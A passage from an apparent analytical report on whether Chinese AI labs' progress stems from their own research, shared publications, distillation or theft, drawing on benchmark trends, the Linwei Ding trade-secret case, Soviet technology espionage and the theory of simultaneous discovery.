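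Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. If it improved on Kimi K3 only as fast as the frontier usually rises, it would score about 161, roughly 13 points below Fable 5.2 and slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April. China would then be about seven and a half months behind in early December. If K3 were still the best Chinese model, the gap would be about 17 points, or nine months counting from GPT-5.4 Pro. The estimate for K3.1 Pro is rough, and the model may well have improved faster than this assumes.

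Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, above GPT-6 Astra's 53 and three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, EconoTimes reported in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The same article said that on a separate index the model had matched a closed American model after 93 days. Unless the test changed, American labs regained most of their earlier lead in six weeks. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warns that the gap could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect.

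### Tuned scores and unreleased models

Benchmark scores can exaggerate how good a model is. Most crudely, a lab can train the model on the test questions. It can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a popular test, so that the model improves more at the test than at the work the test is meant to measure. It can run the model at its most expensive setting, or choose which results to publish. Labs outside China can do this too, but Epoch AI finds some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune for benchmarks more aggressively than others. If so, the true gap is larger than the ECI indicates.

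Moonshot's announcement of K3 is a mild example of how a lab's choice of benchmarks can flatter its model. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 points out, 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work, and none tested serious mathematics or the handling of very long texts. Moonshot also ran all 35 at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured K3's cost at $0.94 a task, compared with $0.04 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

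Private tests are harder to tune for than public ones because the developer never sees the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a private test of office work on unpublished files, scored by an Elo rating, which is calculated by comparing models in pairs. K3 got 1543, second only to Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and 727 points above Moonshot's previous model. But a security researcher quoted by thezvi found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of a private set of hacking tests. So K3's public scores reflect real skill, but that skill varies more between tasks than the scores suggest.

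K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of K3, is even more uneven. In three months it went from 13% to 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming at a computer's command line. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that its score on a hard physics test rose only from 23% to 25% over the same period. By Moonshot's own figures, it is also 30 points behind GPT-6 Astra on a version of Terminal-Bench for scientific computing. This pattern could come from tuning to a particular test, since a general improvement at command-line work might be expected to carry over more. It fits heavy practice on ordinary programming equally well, because the scientific version also demands knowledge that the ordinary one doesn't. Artificial Analysis's 67% was slightly above the 65.7% that Moonshot had reported, so Moonshot did not inflate its score.

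Unreleased models also make the gap look smaller than it is. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and scaling01 puts it at about 161 on the ECI. The best public model that day scored 156.2, so the real frontier was about five points, or some four months, ahead. When Moonshot released K3 in July, Anthropic's staff had been using a better model for nearly five months.

Counting unreleased models would widen the gap only if American labs hold theirs back for longer than Chinese labs do, since Chinese labs must have unreleased models too. American labs probably do hold back longer. According to thezvi, DeepSeek released R1 almost as soon as it was usable, and scaling01 thinks more thorough American safety testing could add about a month. In July, scaling01 supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic had already finished GPT-6 and Fable 5.1, and that K3 looked close only because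 neither was out. Both models came out within months, with scores of 166 and 164.

### How often the Chinese lead changed hands

The labs' order relative to one another bears more directly on where their capabilities came from than their distance from the frontier does. The lab with the highest Chinese score on the ECI changed ten times between R1 and Kimi K3. Moonshot took the lead four times, Alibaba three times and Zhipu once, while DeepSeek, which led at the start, retook it twice. MiniMax never led. If one lab had a very valuable source of capability that the others lacked, such as stolen weights, it should have stayed ahead of them.

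Changes of leader are weaker evidence than they seem, because staggered releases produce them even between equal labs. If two equal labs both keep pace with the frontier, at 14 points a year, the one that releases its model two months later will score about 2.3 points higher because it had two more months to work. Its rival will retake the lead with its next model, and the lead will keep switching with each release.

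The following table compares the margin at each change with what the delay alone would have produced.

| New leader | Days since previous leader's release | Points expected from the delay | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking, Jul 2025 | 58 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | 66 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Nov 2025 | 38 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, Dec 2025 | 25 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
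| Kimi K2.5, Jan 2026 | 57 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus, Mar 2026 | 63 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.1, Apr 2026 | 7 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Kimi K2.6, Apr 2026 | 13 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 29 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 58 | 2.2 | 3.8 |

In six of the ten cases, the new leader gained fewer points than the delay would predict, and over the whole period the expected and actual gains were both between 15 and 16 points. The top Chinese score therefore rose at almost exactly the same rate as the American frontier, though different labs held it at different times. Only GLM-5.1, Qwen3.7-Max and Kimi K3 beat the expected gain by more than a point, and most of these scores are uncertain by about two points either way.

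Three of the changes were by less than half a point and could easily be measurement error. Without them, Moonshot would have had no lead to retake in January 2026, so a fourth change also drops out and six remain. In Epoch AI's earlier analysis, whose newest models date from December 2025, neither Kimi K2 Thinking nor DeepSeek-V3.2 had overtaken Alibaba. tomwong001's *US vs China frontier model Elo over time* ranks models by Elo rating instead. Its list of Chinese leaders also changes lab six times, but ends with DeepSeek's V4-Pro in front, which trailed Kimi K2.6 on the ECI.

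Even so, the changes in the lead limit how large any one lab's lasting advantage can have been. Moonshot led most often, and its four leading models came out between 82 and 87 days apart. If Moonshot had been steadily five points better than its rivals, they would have needed more than four months to catch up with each model, and Moonshot would have replaced it before then. But another lab took the lead in each of those intervals. A steady advantage of up to about three points could have gone unnoticed, because a rival gains roughly that much by releasing at the end of an 87-day interval, but a much larger one should have been visible.

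This limits a lab's overall advantage, but not the value of anything it may have taken. A weak lab could have stolen something very useful and only caught up with the rest, so the thief need not be a leader and might be a lab that would otherwise have dropped out. Stolen material also loses value over time. Weights taken in early 2025 could have helped a lab for a few months and been worth little a year later, when everyone had something better.

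The other three hypotheses all fit frequent changes of lead. Labs that draw on the same source, American or Chinese, should stay close in capability, so the lab with the latest release is usually ahead. Independent labs could trade places just as often if they happened to be about equally good, but without a shared source to keep them close, their capabilities should diverge over time.

The five labs were nearly level in early 2026, but whatever they shared did not keep them that way. In mid-February their best models were within 2.0 points of one another, which is less than two months of progress. That is remarkably close for organisations with such different budgets, and it fits well with a shared source of capability. The spread grew to 5.8 points by mid-June and 9.6 by mid-August. Part of the later widening is due to timing, because Zhipu and MiniMax had released nothing since June. But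 MiniMax was already behind when it released M3, which scored 5.8 points less than the model Alibaba had released two weeks earlier.

The timing of jumps in Chinese scores does little to show whether they come from new American models or from one Chinese lab's publications, because releases are too frequent. American labs set a new ECI record every seven or eight weeks on average between September 2024 and June 2026, so almost any Chinese release follows one fairly closely, whatever the source of its gains. On the Intelligence Index, scaling01 found that Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, and offered large-scale distillation as one possible reason among several. There is no such acceleration on the ECI, where the best Chinese score rose at about 13.5 points a year from May 2025 to July 2026, slightly slower than the frontier.

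### Labs that fell back

Published designs and American chatbots were available to far more than five Chinese companies, and some of those companies did badly. The clearest case is 01.AI, a start-up founded by Kai-Fu Lee, who had once run Google's business in China. In November 2023 its Yi-34B scored 117.0 on the ECI, nearly level with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than four points above the best Alibaba model with a score at the time. In early 2025 the company gave up training very large models of its own. Baichuan, another well-funded start-up, turned to medical AI. Epoch AI's data include no models from either company after early 2024, and none at all from the search company Baidu, although Baidu has continued to release its Ernie models. A missing score may only mean that nobody ran enough tests.

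These cases show that access to a shared source was not enough to bring a lab near the frontier. They are weaker evidence on whether that access was necessary. 01.AI is also hard to compare with Moonshot and Zhipu because it decided to stop just as DeepSeek was publishing V3 and R1, well before the faster progress that scaling01 tentatively links to distillation. It could learn from Meta's open models and early versions of ChatGPT, but it had hardly any of the material that Moonshot and Zhipu could use a year later.

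MiniMax is a better test, because it was still training large models throughout. It could read the same papers as Moonshot and query the same American models. Between February and June 2026, the frontier trend rose by about four points, while MiniMax's score rose by one. Meanwhile, the phone maker Xiaomi had built an open-weight model good enough that Franzen names it first among those K3.1 Pro overtook in October. If a shared source helped these labs, it helped some much more than others, and the difference must come from something particular to each lab, such as money, computing power or skill.

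## Whether stolen secrets would help one lab or many

Premise 2, that theft would have helped only one or a few labs, depends on what the thief took. Model weights, code, training methods and research plans differ in how easily they spread between rival firms and how long they stay useful.

### Model weights

Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer that in a little over two hours. The copy works as well as the original, so a thief could supply five labs with little more effort than supplying one.

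Using the weights takes moderate skill. Engineers need software that runs the model, which they may have to write themselves, and enough chips to serve it to customers. All five labs already run and serve their own models. The weights do not include the training data or methods, so a lab that has only the weights can run and fine-tune the model but cannot build its successor.

Stolen weights also become outdated quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Claude Fable 5 on the ECI, a gap that Chinese labs would close in under five months at their recent pace. A lab with Fable 5's weights would have had a large lead over its Chinese rivals for about that long, and would then have needed to steal newer weights to stay ahead.

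The crudest use of stolen weights, releasing them under a new name, would be easy to detect. All five labs have published the weights of many of their models, and an American company can compare any of these with its own secret weights. A match would still be detectable after ordinary fine-tuning, and it would be hard to explain innocently. No American company has publicly reported such a match.

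A careful lab that stole a model would run it privately, collect its answers and train a model of a different design on them. The new model would look like the result of ordinary distillation, and the victim would find no trace in its logs because the lab never used its service. If the lab then published the new model under a permissive licence, rivals could lawfully train on its answers and gain some of the benefit of the theft within months.

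### Code and training methods

Code is as easy to copy as weights but harder for another firm to use. Developers write training software for particular chips, networks and in-house tools, so a lab with different equipment has to rewrite much of it. The code also loses value when its owner moves to new chips. The method behind the code can stay useful much longer. Google researchers published the transformer, the basic design of modern language models, in 2017, and all five labs still build on it.

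A method is also easier to pass on, because it may fit in a few sentences that departing staff can remember and the lab may publish. Suppose one lab stole a way of keeping large training runs stable and published it as its own work. The other four could adopt it in good faith, and one theft would then have helped all five labs.

How much a lab gains from stolen code or methods depends on its ability to use outside knowledge, which economists call absorptive capacity. That ability depends on the skill the lab already has. A lab usually has to adjust a method to its own data and chips, and a lab that can't run the necessary experiments gains little.

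Code and methods leave no clear traces in a released model. Nobody can tell from the weights alone which software trained them. The weights do reveal some design choices, but not whether the lab invented them, read about them or stole them.

### Research plans

A research plan records what a rival intends to try, and often what it has already tried without success. Anyone who knows the plan can pass it on in conversation. It may go out of date even faster than weights, because a product release reveals much of it. Before OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, other labs would have benefited from knowing how heavily the company was committed to models that reason at length. After the release, every lab could see that the approach worked.

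A lab that receives a plan still has to do all the work, so using a plan takes more skill than using weights. Plans mainly help a lab avoid wasting scarce computing power on ideas that have already failed for a rival. A released model contains no sign that its developer skipped those experiments.

### Reasons to keep a secret close

An intelligence service that obtains a secret has good reason to share it with few people, since any recipient might leak it or make the victim suspicious. If each lab had a 5% chance of exposing the source in a given year (an invented figure), supplying five labs instead of one would raise the yearly risk to about 23%.

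The KGB suffered heavy losses this way after French intelligence recruited Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated stolen technology, in 1981 and gave him the code name Farewell. Weiss, who worked on the White House response, describes the results in *The Farewell Dossier*. Vetrov supplied 4,000 KGB documents, which identified more than 200 officers of Line X, the KGB's technology-collection arm. Western governments expelled or exposed about 200 officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed. The CIA also used the KGB's list of wanted items to plant doctored versions, including computer chips that ended up in Soviet military equipment. Vetrov worked at the KGB rather than for any recipient of the stolen technology, but the KGB needed the lists and summaries he copied because it collected for so many recipients.

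A lab that stole model weights would have reason not to share them with a competitor, because sharing would erase the advantage it had gained and give the competitor evidence of a crime.

A freelance thief would sell to several labs if that earned more than selling to one. Suppose there are five labs, and each would pay $100 million for weights that no rival had but only $15 million if all five had them. Selling to all five would bring in $75 million, so the thief would earn more from an exclusive sale. If each lab would still pay $30 million, selling to all five would bring in $150 million and be the better choice. Buyers might also doubt any promise of exclusivity, because the seller keeps a copy, which would lower the price of an exclusive sale.

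### How the Soviet Union shared what it stole

The strongest evidence against premise 2 is that the Soviet state distributed stolen technology on a large scale. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes the system. Weapon designers in 12 industries requested specific Western documents and equipment. The Military Industrial Commission (VPK) compiled their requests into a list and assigned the items to the KGB, military intelligence, the trade ministry and East European services, among others. A state committee processed what came in and monitored how well the industries used it. From 1976 to 1980 the system collected over 400,000 documents and 30,000 pieces of equipment, and by the early 1980s it was helping more than 5,000 military research projects a year.

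Some material helped several industries. The Soviet ministries for aviation, communications equipment and electronics jointly requested memory for a cruise-missile computer. The Soviets estimated that documents on the American F-18 fighter saved their aviation and radar industries about five years of development.

The benefits were uneven, however. The electronics industry and the armour and electro-optics industry accounted for more than half of the projects that benefited, and only about a fifth of the documents were used to improve equipment. The totals may also be too high, because the Pentagon published them to argue for better protection of Western technology and Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings, but even much lower totals would show that stolen technology had many users.

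Soviet atomic espionage served a single programme. During and after the Second World War, the physicist Klaus Fuchs and others gave the Soviet Union details of the American bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific head, used the intelligence to guide colleagues, most of whom did not know where it came from. Because the Soviet Union had only one bomb programme, the case is weak evidence that a state will restrict a secret to one user when there are several possible ones. According to Weiss, knowledge from the period's spies also spread when two former members of the Rosenberg spy network later set up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry.

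The VPK is also an imperfect comparison for China's AI industry. Soviet ministries made different weapons, so tank designers lost nothing when aircraft designers received American radar documents. Chinese labs sell similar models to the same customers, so none would want its rivals to get the same stolen material. A Chinese agency that wanted to strengthen the whole industry could still give the material to all of them.

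All this sharing did not bring Soviet computing up to Western standards. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept most of its part number. Yet Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's science adviser, wrote in 1994 that Soviet computers and microelectronics had trailed the West by 15 years. A copied chip design still has to be manufactured, and the Pentagon expected copying to become slower as chips grew more complex. Stolen weights would be more useful than stolen chip designs because they work as soon as someone loads them, but the recipient would depend just as much on further thefts to keep up.

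### The Linwei Ding case

American courts have examined one theft of AI secrets for Chinese companies in detail. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied text from internal documents into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. According to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

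The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* lists the stolen secrets as the design of Google's AI chips and custom network cards, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. This material could have helped someone build a data centre for training models. The list does not include any model's weights.

The case involved two Chinese start-ups. According to NTD's *Former Google Engineer Faces New Charges Over Alleged Theft of AI Secrets*, Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology offered Ding the job of chief technology officer in June 2022 at about $14,800 a month. Ding founded the other, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in 2023 and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

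In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, and in August Judge Vince Chhabria overturned those seven counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found "no indication" that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day short of a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

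The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. The department sanctioned the incubator for financial or other support connected to the theft, according to IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026).

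None of the five labs is among the start-ups or the sanctioned entities, and the charges do not connect any of them to Google's files. It is also unclear whether anyone used the files. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury Ding "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". The convictions do not settle this, because a person can be guilty of stealing a trade secret without using it.

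The case is weaker support for premise 2 than it first appears. Ding apparently meant to build his own business on the secrets, but that business could have helped many labs. A company that builds a supercomputer from stolen designs can rent it to any lab without showing them the designs.

### Public evidence about the five labs

No public evidence links any of the five labs to stolen weights or unpublished code. American officials accuse Chinese labs of theft, but the conduct they describe is unauthorised distillation. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) names all five labs, and its summary describes ways of getting access to American models, such as shared subscriptions and proxies. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about this, which is much less than organising it the way the VPK did.

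*How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also spoke of "theft" when he threatened Chinese labs with sanctions in July 2026. Bessent cited "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones. A model can pick up a watermark by training on another model's answers, so the watermarks are not evidence that anyone stole model weights.

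China's commerce ministry says the country's AI progress has "nothing to do with" stealing trade secrets, but it would presumably say so either way. The lack of public evidence of theft is more informative, though less so than it might seem. The KGB set up its technology-collection unit in 1970, and Western governments could not document the effort until Vetrov's papers arrived in 1981. Weiss recalls that officials answered earlier warnings with "no evidence". A company today might not notice a theft, or might keep it quiet. The lack of evidence is most informative about copied weights, because American companies can check published Chinese models for them.

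### How far the premise holds

Even a small chance that stolen material spreads makes a large difference to the argument from five successes. In the worked example, five successes were about 860 times as probable under independent capacity as under an exclusive source. Suppose instead that stolen material has one chance in ten of reaching all five labs, and that each lab then has a 0.8 chance of getting near the frontier. Otherwise only one lab benefits, as before. The probability of five successes is now

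0.1 × 0.8⁵ + 0.9 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.033

and the ratio drops from 860 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1. If the chance of spreading is only one in a hundred, the ratio is still no more than about 23 to 1.

Premise 2 is therefore most likely to hold for weights, because a lab has every commercial reason to keep them to itself. It would fail if a state agency or a freelance seller supplied several labs, but there is no public sign that either has happened. The premise holds fairly well for code, since few firms can use another's software without rebuilding it, but a supplier of computing power could spread the benefit to many labs. Research plans can also spread to many labs, but they help only labs that are already skilled, and not for long. For training methods, the premise holds only until the lab publishes them or its staff leave. If one theft did help all five labs, what was stolen was most likely a training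 method, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that theft from the ordinary spread of ideas.

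## Simultaneous discovery as evidence about where technology comes from

Two labs that publish the same method within days of each other may have taken it from the same source or worked it out independently. Sociologists call such cases multiple discoveries, or multiples, and have argued for a century about what they show.

### The case that inventions are inevitable

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. If they were right, and everything a lab needed to build a reasoning model was available by late 2024, several labs would have built one soon afterwards without stealing anything.

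The sociologist Robert Merton (1961) went further, arguing in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, so a discovery made by only one person is the exception that needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century scientist who left many findings unpublished. Later scientists made the same discoveries, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts.

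Merton (1963) argues in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. In AI, a single product launch can attract enough investigators almost overnight.

### How chance produces multiples

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, whose books include *Creativity in Science*, showed that multiples can occur without any discovery being inevitable. In his chance model, many people try to make a discovery and each has a small probability of succeeding. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. If *m* is the average number of successes, the probability of exactly *k* successes is

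P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

| Average number of successes (*m*) | Nobody succeeds | One succeeds | Two or more succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94.2% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 3 | 5.0% | 14.9% | 80.1% |

If 1,000 possible discoveries averaged one discoverer each, following a Poisson distribution, about 264 would have two or more discoverers, enough for a much longer list than Ogburn and Thomas's. But about 368 would have none, so these discoveries would be far from inevitable.

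The model treats attempts as independent once the average is fixed. But a common cause, such as a new instrument, a published result or a leaked secret, can raise the average for everyone at once. A simultaneous discovery is therefore evidence that the average was high, but not of what made it high.

### Objections to the lists

Many of the listed multiples are really several different discoveries. *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison. Whether they all invented the same thing depends on how broadly we describe it, and broader descriptions produce more multiples. For example, many labs taught a model to reason with RL in 2025, but only one of them might have used a particular formula for updating the model.

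Later inventors had often heard of earlier ones, too. Someone who improves a known but unreliable lamp is not making an independent discovery. Cavendish's unpublished findings are better evidence of independent discovery, because the scientists who later rediscovered them could not have read his work.

The lists also leave out discoveries that only one person made and attempts that failed, so they cannot show how common multiples are. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several attempts to measure this. The economists Hill and Stein used a database where structural biologists confidentially submit protein models before publication, which reveals when two teams have been working on the same protein. They found multiple discovery for 2.9% of proteins. A 1966 survey of 1,947 academics implies that rivals beat researchers to about 2.5% of their projects. The rate of multiple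 discovery among American patents was only about 0.02%.

In Simonton's model, a rate of 3% among completed discoveries corresponds to an average of about 0.06, the first row of the table. Most ideas of that kind would go undiscovered for a long time if their discoverer gave up. Clancy calculates that if someone else has a 2–3% chance of publishing an abandoned idea each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody does so in 20 years. However, Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people expect to be important, and after o1 people clearly expected reasoning models to be important.

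### Simultaneous discoveries as natural experiments

Some researchers use multiples to study other questions. Michaël Bikard identified 10,927 pairs of papers, which he calls "idea twins", by finding papers that later authors repeatedly cite together in the same brackets. These pairs also tend to have similar wording and publication dates, and journals often print them back to back. Since both papers report the same idea, differences in how people later use them must come from something else, such as the authors' reputation or location. Hill and Stein similarly used their protein data to measure what scientists lose when a rival publishes first.

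Testing whether discoveries would happen anyway requires a different experiment, in which two groups of scientists stop communicating. The First World War was close to such an experiment. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended. This counts against the idea that discoveries are inevitable, because if they were, both sides should have kept working on much the same things.

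The Cold War had similar effects on mathematics. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years and found nobody in the United States who could help. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

When scientists lose contact with each other, their work tends to diverge, so the close resemblance between Chinese and American AI research suggests that Chinese labs have followed American work closely. They can do that lawfully by reading papers and using products, and the resemblance alone is not evidence that they did anything more.

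### Imitation after a proof of possibility

An announcement can set off imitation without revealing a method. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's 1954 run, which other runners soon matched. Knowing that something works makes it easier to justify spending money on it and persisting after early failures. It may also rule out some approaches, and gives imitators a result to measure themselves against.

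An announcement can make it likely that several groups will succeed at the same thing, even if nobody leaks anything. To take invented numbers, suppose six groups are working on a speculative idea, each with a 1% chance of success. The probability that two or more succeed is about 0.2%. Then a company announces a product based on the idea. Sixty groups now try, and each has a 5% chance because it knows roughly where to look. The probability that two or more succeed rises to about 80%.

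A real example is AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. The team knew only that the program learned the whole task end to end, applied attention to sets of related protein sequences, and had a special component for handling three-dimensional structure. DeepMind did not publish the detailed design or the training methods until 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own program, RoseTTAFold.

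RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and may have used about half as much computing power. The academics reached most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy without the details of its method, though those details would probably have helped. They also knew more than that AlphaFold 2 worked, because they had a rough outline of its method, and even a rough outline rules out many alternatives.

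OpenAI's o1 gave other labs a similar starting point in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used RL to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more training and more thinking time. It did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

### DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot submitted its paper *Kimi k1.5* (2025) two days later. Both labs were following OpenAI's o1, which *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up* credits with pioneering the use of reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. Moonshot says k1.5 matched o1's performance.

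DeepSeek and Moonshot used similar methods. Both trained a model to write long chains of reasoning and rewarded it mainly for reaching the right answer. Neither used a value model, a second large network that estimates how well an attempt is going. Moonshot also didn't use tree search, which explores many branching lines of reasoning, or process rewards, which grade each step. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to grade reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit them.

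The labs differed in how they updated the model. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek describes using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the common RL method that compares each attempt with its group's average. It turns an attempt's reward *r* into an "advantage":

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. If four are right and earn a reward of 1, and the other twelve earn 0, the right ones have an advantage of about 1.73 and the wrong ones about −0.58. Moonshot used a variant of mirror descent, which increases the reward while penalising large changes to the model in one update. GRPO has a similar penalty, so the two methods are closely related.

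DeepSeek and Moonshot also started differently. DeepSeek trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, without supervised fine-tuning. During RL, its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 itself on thousands of examples. Moonshot also began with fine-tuning, but trained k1.5 on images as well as text.

Published research explains part of the resemblance. DeepSeek had described GRPO in 2024, so Moonshot could have learned from it that a value model was unnecessary. But in *Kimi k1.5*, Moonshot says that earlier published work on RL for language models "has not produced competitive results". If so, each lab had to find out for itself what worked on a large model.

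### Two methods for sparse attention

A month later, both labs again published similar work, this time on methods to reduce the computation that attention requires. *Native Sparse Attention* (NSA; Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepSeek's method. *MoBA* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), submitted on 18 February, presents Moonshot's.

Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Yuan and colleagues estimate that, at a length of 64,000 tokens, attention takes up 70–80% of the time a model needs to generate text. Both methods divide the text into blocks, estimate with little computation which blocks matter for the current token, and apply full attention only to those.

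MoBA, short for Mixture of Block Attention, borrows its selection rule from mixtures of experts. The model represents what the current token is looking for as a list of numbers, *q*, and what each earlier token offers as another list, called its key. The score of a block is

score = q · (average of the keys in the block)

The model then attends to the blocks with the highest scores, always including the one that contains the current token. If it divides 64,000 tokens into 125 blocks of 512 and chooses three, it attends to 1,536 tokens, or 2.4% of the text.

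NSA is more elaborate and has three branches. One attends to a learned summary of every block, another attends in full to the blocks whose summaries seemed most relevant, and the third attends to the most recent tokens. The model learns how much weight to give each branch.

The labs also had different priorities. DeepSeek designed NSA to run fast on existing chips and to be used from the start of training, and tested it on a 27-billion-parameter model. Moonshot designed MoBA so that a model could switch between it and full attention, which makes it easier to add to existing models. In November, *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (Xiao, Guo et al., 2025) reported that MoBA still lacked an efficient GPU implementation and provided one.

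Neither lab could have developed its method after reading the other's paper. The papers came out in the same month. By then, Moonshot was already using MoBA to serve Kimi's users, and DeepSeek had trained its test model on 260 billion tokens. The labs might still have heard about each other's work informally.

Both labs had read about the same new need and the same partial solutions, which is enough to explain the coincidence. Both papers cite Quest and MInference, earlier methods that let a trained model skip parts of a text when it runs, and both note that these methods do little to reduce the computation needed for training. Both also cite OpenAI's reasoning models and R1 as reasons models need to handle longer texts.

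Moonshot was reading its Chinese rivals' work closely too. Lu and colleagues cited R1 within a month of its release, and they tested smaller blocks partly because DeepSeek and Qwen had reported gains from dividing a mixture of experts more finely. So although the two attention methods were engineered separately, they are not statistically independent.

### Telling research from copying

Both pairs show that at least two Chinese labs had the knowledge and skill needed for these methods by early 2025, but not whether the knowledge came from their own research, publications or copying.

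If an OpenAI employee had told DeepSeek and Moonshot that o1 needed neither tree search nor process rewards, R1 and k1.5 would have the same broad approach but different details, which is what we see. We would see the same thing if both labs had tried those methods and found that a simpler one worked better. There is no public evidence of such a tip, but the timing doesn't rule it out.

Shared mistakes would be stronger evidence of a common source than shared successes. If two students give the same right answer in an exam, both may know the subject, but the same unusual wrong answer suggests copying. Similarly, an unnecessary step or odd setting found in the training of both R1 and k1.5 would be stronger evidence than the fact that both were trained with rewards for correct answers, an approach any competent lab might have reached.

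Copying can also be unintentional. DeepSeek says it trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but acknowledges that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says the large amount of reasoning in the training data helped the base model produce plausible solutions, which RL could then reinforce. So even R1-Zero, which had no fine-tuning examples, may have gained some of its ability from American models.

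These two pairs stand out because they coincided, so they can't be used to estimate how often Chinese labs make the same discovery. They also come from only two of the five labs, so they aren't evidence of how Zhipu, MiniMax or Alibaba learned to build reasoning models.

Anthropic is a useful comparison from outside China. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If that is true, Anthropic had probably done most of the work already, and a skilled lab needed little more than the news that the approach worked. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and the two companies are in the same city, so Anthropic may have had informal sources of information that DeepSeek and Moonshot lacked.

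## Different designs and training methods in the five model families

DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their first reasoning models in similar ways, but the five labs' models have since become quite different in architecture, or internal design. Architecture is easier to check than training because anyone can read it from an open-weight model's released files. The labs' technical reports also describe alternatives they tried. The most informative parts are the ablations, experiments in which a lab trains models that differ in one component and compares the results.

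### Moonshot's optimiser and linear attention

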